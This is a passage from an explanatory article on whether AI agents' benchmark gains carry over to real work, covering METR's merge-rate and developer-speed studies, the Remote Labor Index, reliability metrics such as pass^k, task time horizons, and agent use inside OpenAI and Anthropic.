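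METR recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects. They reviewed 296 changes by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, covering 95 of the 500 tasks. All but 31 of these changes had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years earlier, and would have merged only 68% of them. They didn't know which changes came from people. METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so 100% means that maintainers would merge the model's changes as often as the human ones.

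Even after this adjustment, the merge rate was 24.2 percentage points lower than the test success rate. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of tasks, and that maintainers would have merged its work on about 23%, or 34% after the adjustment.

Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or didn't follow the project's conventions. A human contributor would normally get comments and submit an improved version, but each agent had only one attempt. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the agents couldn't write acceptable code.

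METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. But the maintainers may have recognised some of the human-written changes from their own projects. If that made them more likely to accept those changes, the 68% is too high and the adjusted gap is too large.

GPT-5's results show how this can affect a ranking. It passed the tests on 61 tasks, compared with 60 for Claude Opus 4 and 63 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but METR found its code quality substantially worse. The gap between test and review scores averages 24.2 points for all five models and 20.6 for the four Claude models, so GPT-5's gap must be about 39 points. It scored about 10 points above the Claude average on the tests but about 8 points below it after review. With 95 tasks, the 8-point deficit could be due to chance, but the 18-point swing probably isn't. GPT-5 also ranked low when users voted on their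 own computer tasks, though there were few votes.

METR's study provides little evidence either way on whether the gap between merge rates and test scores grew as models improved. It estimated that merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but when it left out GPT-5, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. The study also includes no models released after 2025.

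### Do developers finish sooner?

METR also ran a trial in early 2025 to measure whether AI saves programmers time. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. They took about 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them faster. The best models of the time could complete 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own, so the slowdown surprised METR and other experts. The merge study makes it a little less surprising, since code that passes the tests may still take a developer a long time to check and repair.

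In a follow-up that METR published on 24 February 2026, developers from the first trial instead took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, but both margins of error included no effect. By then, many developers left tasks out of the experiment if they didn't want to do them without AI. If AI helped most on those tasks, the estimates of time saved are too low.

This makes the old design hard to keep using. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions the alternative of estimating time savings by automatically analysing coding agents' logs. That avoids asking anyone to work without AI but requires an estimate of how long the person would otherwise have taken.

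Neither trial shows whether a higher-ranked agent saves more time, because METR compared working with AI to working without it, not one agent to another. The first trial's results are also too old to describe current agents.

### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, created by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests agents on real freelance assignments, such as product drawings, animations, data analyses and web apps. It has 240 projects in 23 fields, representing over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page. An agent has to produce the finished files, which people compare with a paid professional's work to decide whether a client would accept them as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that meet this standard.

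When the benchmark came out in 2025, the best agent's automation rate was 2.5%, according to the original paper, *Remote Labor Index*. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports much higher results from July 2026:

| Agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent at launch | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Cowork, the previous leader | 4.17% | 10 |
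| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives Fable 5 a completion rate of 16.1%. That figure probably excludes a few of the 240 projects, since no whole number out of 240 rounds to 16.1%.

The number of acceptable projects from the best agent rose from 6 to 38 in about eight months. The testers also improved the harness during that time, so better models account for only part of the increase.

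Fable 5 still failed about five in six freelance projects when it scored 86.0% on OSWorld-Verified. A high score on short computer tasks is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent can finish a paid job. The difference between the two results isn't a clean measurement of the transfer gap, though, because the freelance projects are much longer and many need design skills that OSWorld doesn't test.

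The ranking looks better, since Opus 4.8 also beat GPT-5.5 on OSWorld 2.0's full completion rate. The two differ by only five projects on the Remote Labor Index, which could be due to chance, but Fable 5's lead of 18 projects over Opus 4.8 is probably real. Even with low scores, a hard test of real work can therefore be more useful than the saturated OSWorld-Verified for choosing between strong agents.

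Epoch's benchmark reviewers label the Remote Labor Index "Not enough info", meaning they couldn't reach a verdict on its quality. Brand and Burnham (2026) had earlier reviewed this benchmark and two similar ones in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expected progress on the benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, but warned that even a high score wouldn't mean agents could replace a whole profession. The projects come with clear instructions and most of the material needed, while an employee often has to find out what the client wants and who has the right files.

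### The same task on another day

An employer also needs to know whether an agent that did a job well once will do it well again. Epoch's staff test didn't measure this because it gave each model one attempt per task, and the best evidence still comes from benchmarks.

In 2024, gpt-4o had about a 25% chance of completing a τ-bench retail task in all eight trials (pass^8), far below its average success rate. Newer agents have done better on other tests. On the normal desktops in the OSWorld experiment by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat GPT-5 by 12.6 points on average success and 15.8 points on completing a task in all three runs. At least for these two models, the one with the higher average was also more reliable.

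But part of that improvement is automatic. Since pass^k can't fall below s^k, where s is the average success rate, an agent that averages 98% has a pass^8 of at least 85%. To see whether an agent has become more consistent for its level of skill, a tester can measure how far its result lies between the lowest and the highest possible values:

consistency = (pass^k − s^k) / (s − s^k)

The result is 0 if the agent has the same chance on every task, and 1 if it always succeeds on the same tasks and always fails on the rest. For k = 3, GPT-5 scores 0.68 and Sonnet 4.6 scores 0.75. Sonnet 4.6's advantage is therefore smaller by this measure than the raw figures suggest. (The gpt-4o figures are for eight attempts on a different benchmark, so they don't belong in the same comparison.)

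*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by researchers at Princeton University, found a similar pattern with many more models. The researchers ran 14 models repeatedly on two benchmarks and measured whether they gave consistent results, coped with small changes, knew when they were likely to be wrong and avoided serious mistakes. Newer models were considerably more accurate than older ones, but only slightly more reliable.

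### Longer tasks and matters of judgment

So far the evidence may make benchmark progress look unimportant for real work, but METR's tests of longer tasks point the other way. METR measures how long a task a model can handle. It times skilled people on many tasks, has the models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve such as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h, the model succeeds half the time.

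Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that this horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

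Models did well on new tasks that take a person days. They should have done badly if years of tuning had only taught them to pass short, familiar tests. Much of the progress on checkable technical work has therefore carried over.

An agent with a 27-hour horizon still fails half of the tasks of that length, so a company can't assume that it can leave the agent alone for that long. How much shorter tasks must be for reliable results depends on b. If b were 1, the agent would succeed on 80% of tasks of about 6.8 hours and 95% of tasks of about 1.4 hours.

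METR also gave models work that a program can't easily grade, and the results were worse. One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

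Still, newer models did better at designing evaluations, as they did on checkable tasks, though they were much weaker at design. METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". METR's Matt Putz expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish. Part of the difficulty is that a few experts' opinions of a few designs are a much rougher measure than hundreds of automatically graded runs.

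### Inside OpenAI and Anthropic

The companies that build agents also use them heavily, and OpenAI has published some results. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI's agents handled 79% of checks on training runs and completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They failed 75% of the time on complex coding for inference, the software that runs finished models. Even at one company, the same agents' success varied widely with the kind of work.

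The 46% is lower than expected from METR's results, since a model with a 27-hour horizon should complete well over half of the tasks that take a person two to four hours. OpenAI's agents may have used models with a shorter horizon, and its researchers may define completion more strictly than METR does. But OpenAI made a similar comparison and found that its models did worse on tasks assigned by employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original set. That is direct evidence against level transfer, although Newsroom America notes that people disagree about what the gap means.

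A workplace completion rate is also hard to compare over time, because employees decide what to give the agent. If the agent improves, they will probably try it on harder work, and the rate could stay at 46% while the agent becomes much more useful. The rate could also rise without any improvement in the agent if employees learn to avoid the tasks it fails. A benchmark with fixed tasks doesn't have this problem, which is one reason to keep using benchmarks alongside measurements of real use.

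Some OpenAI researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents. The company evidently thinks the successes are worth the money, but the spending doesn't show how much more research gets done.

METR tried to estimate that effect at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's assessment that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half. The plausible range is wide, from about 1.3 to 3 times, and METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's own contribution to the research. If that is right, agents' benchmark gains have come with a large effect on at least one kind of real work.

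Outsiders can't fully check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The estimate of how much agents help with real research also depends on benchmark scores, because it uses the Epoch Capabilities Index to measure how fast Anthropic's models have improved. If newer models are better fitted to the benchmarks than older ones, some of the apparent acceleration could come from that.
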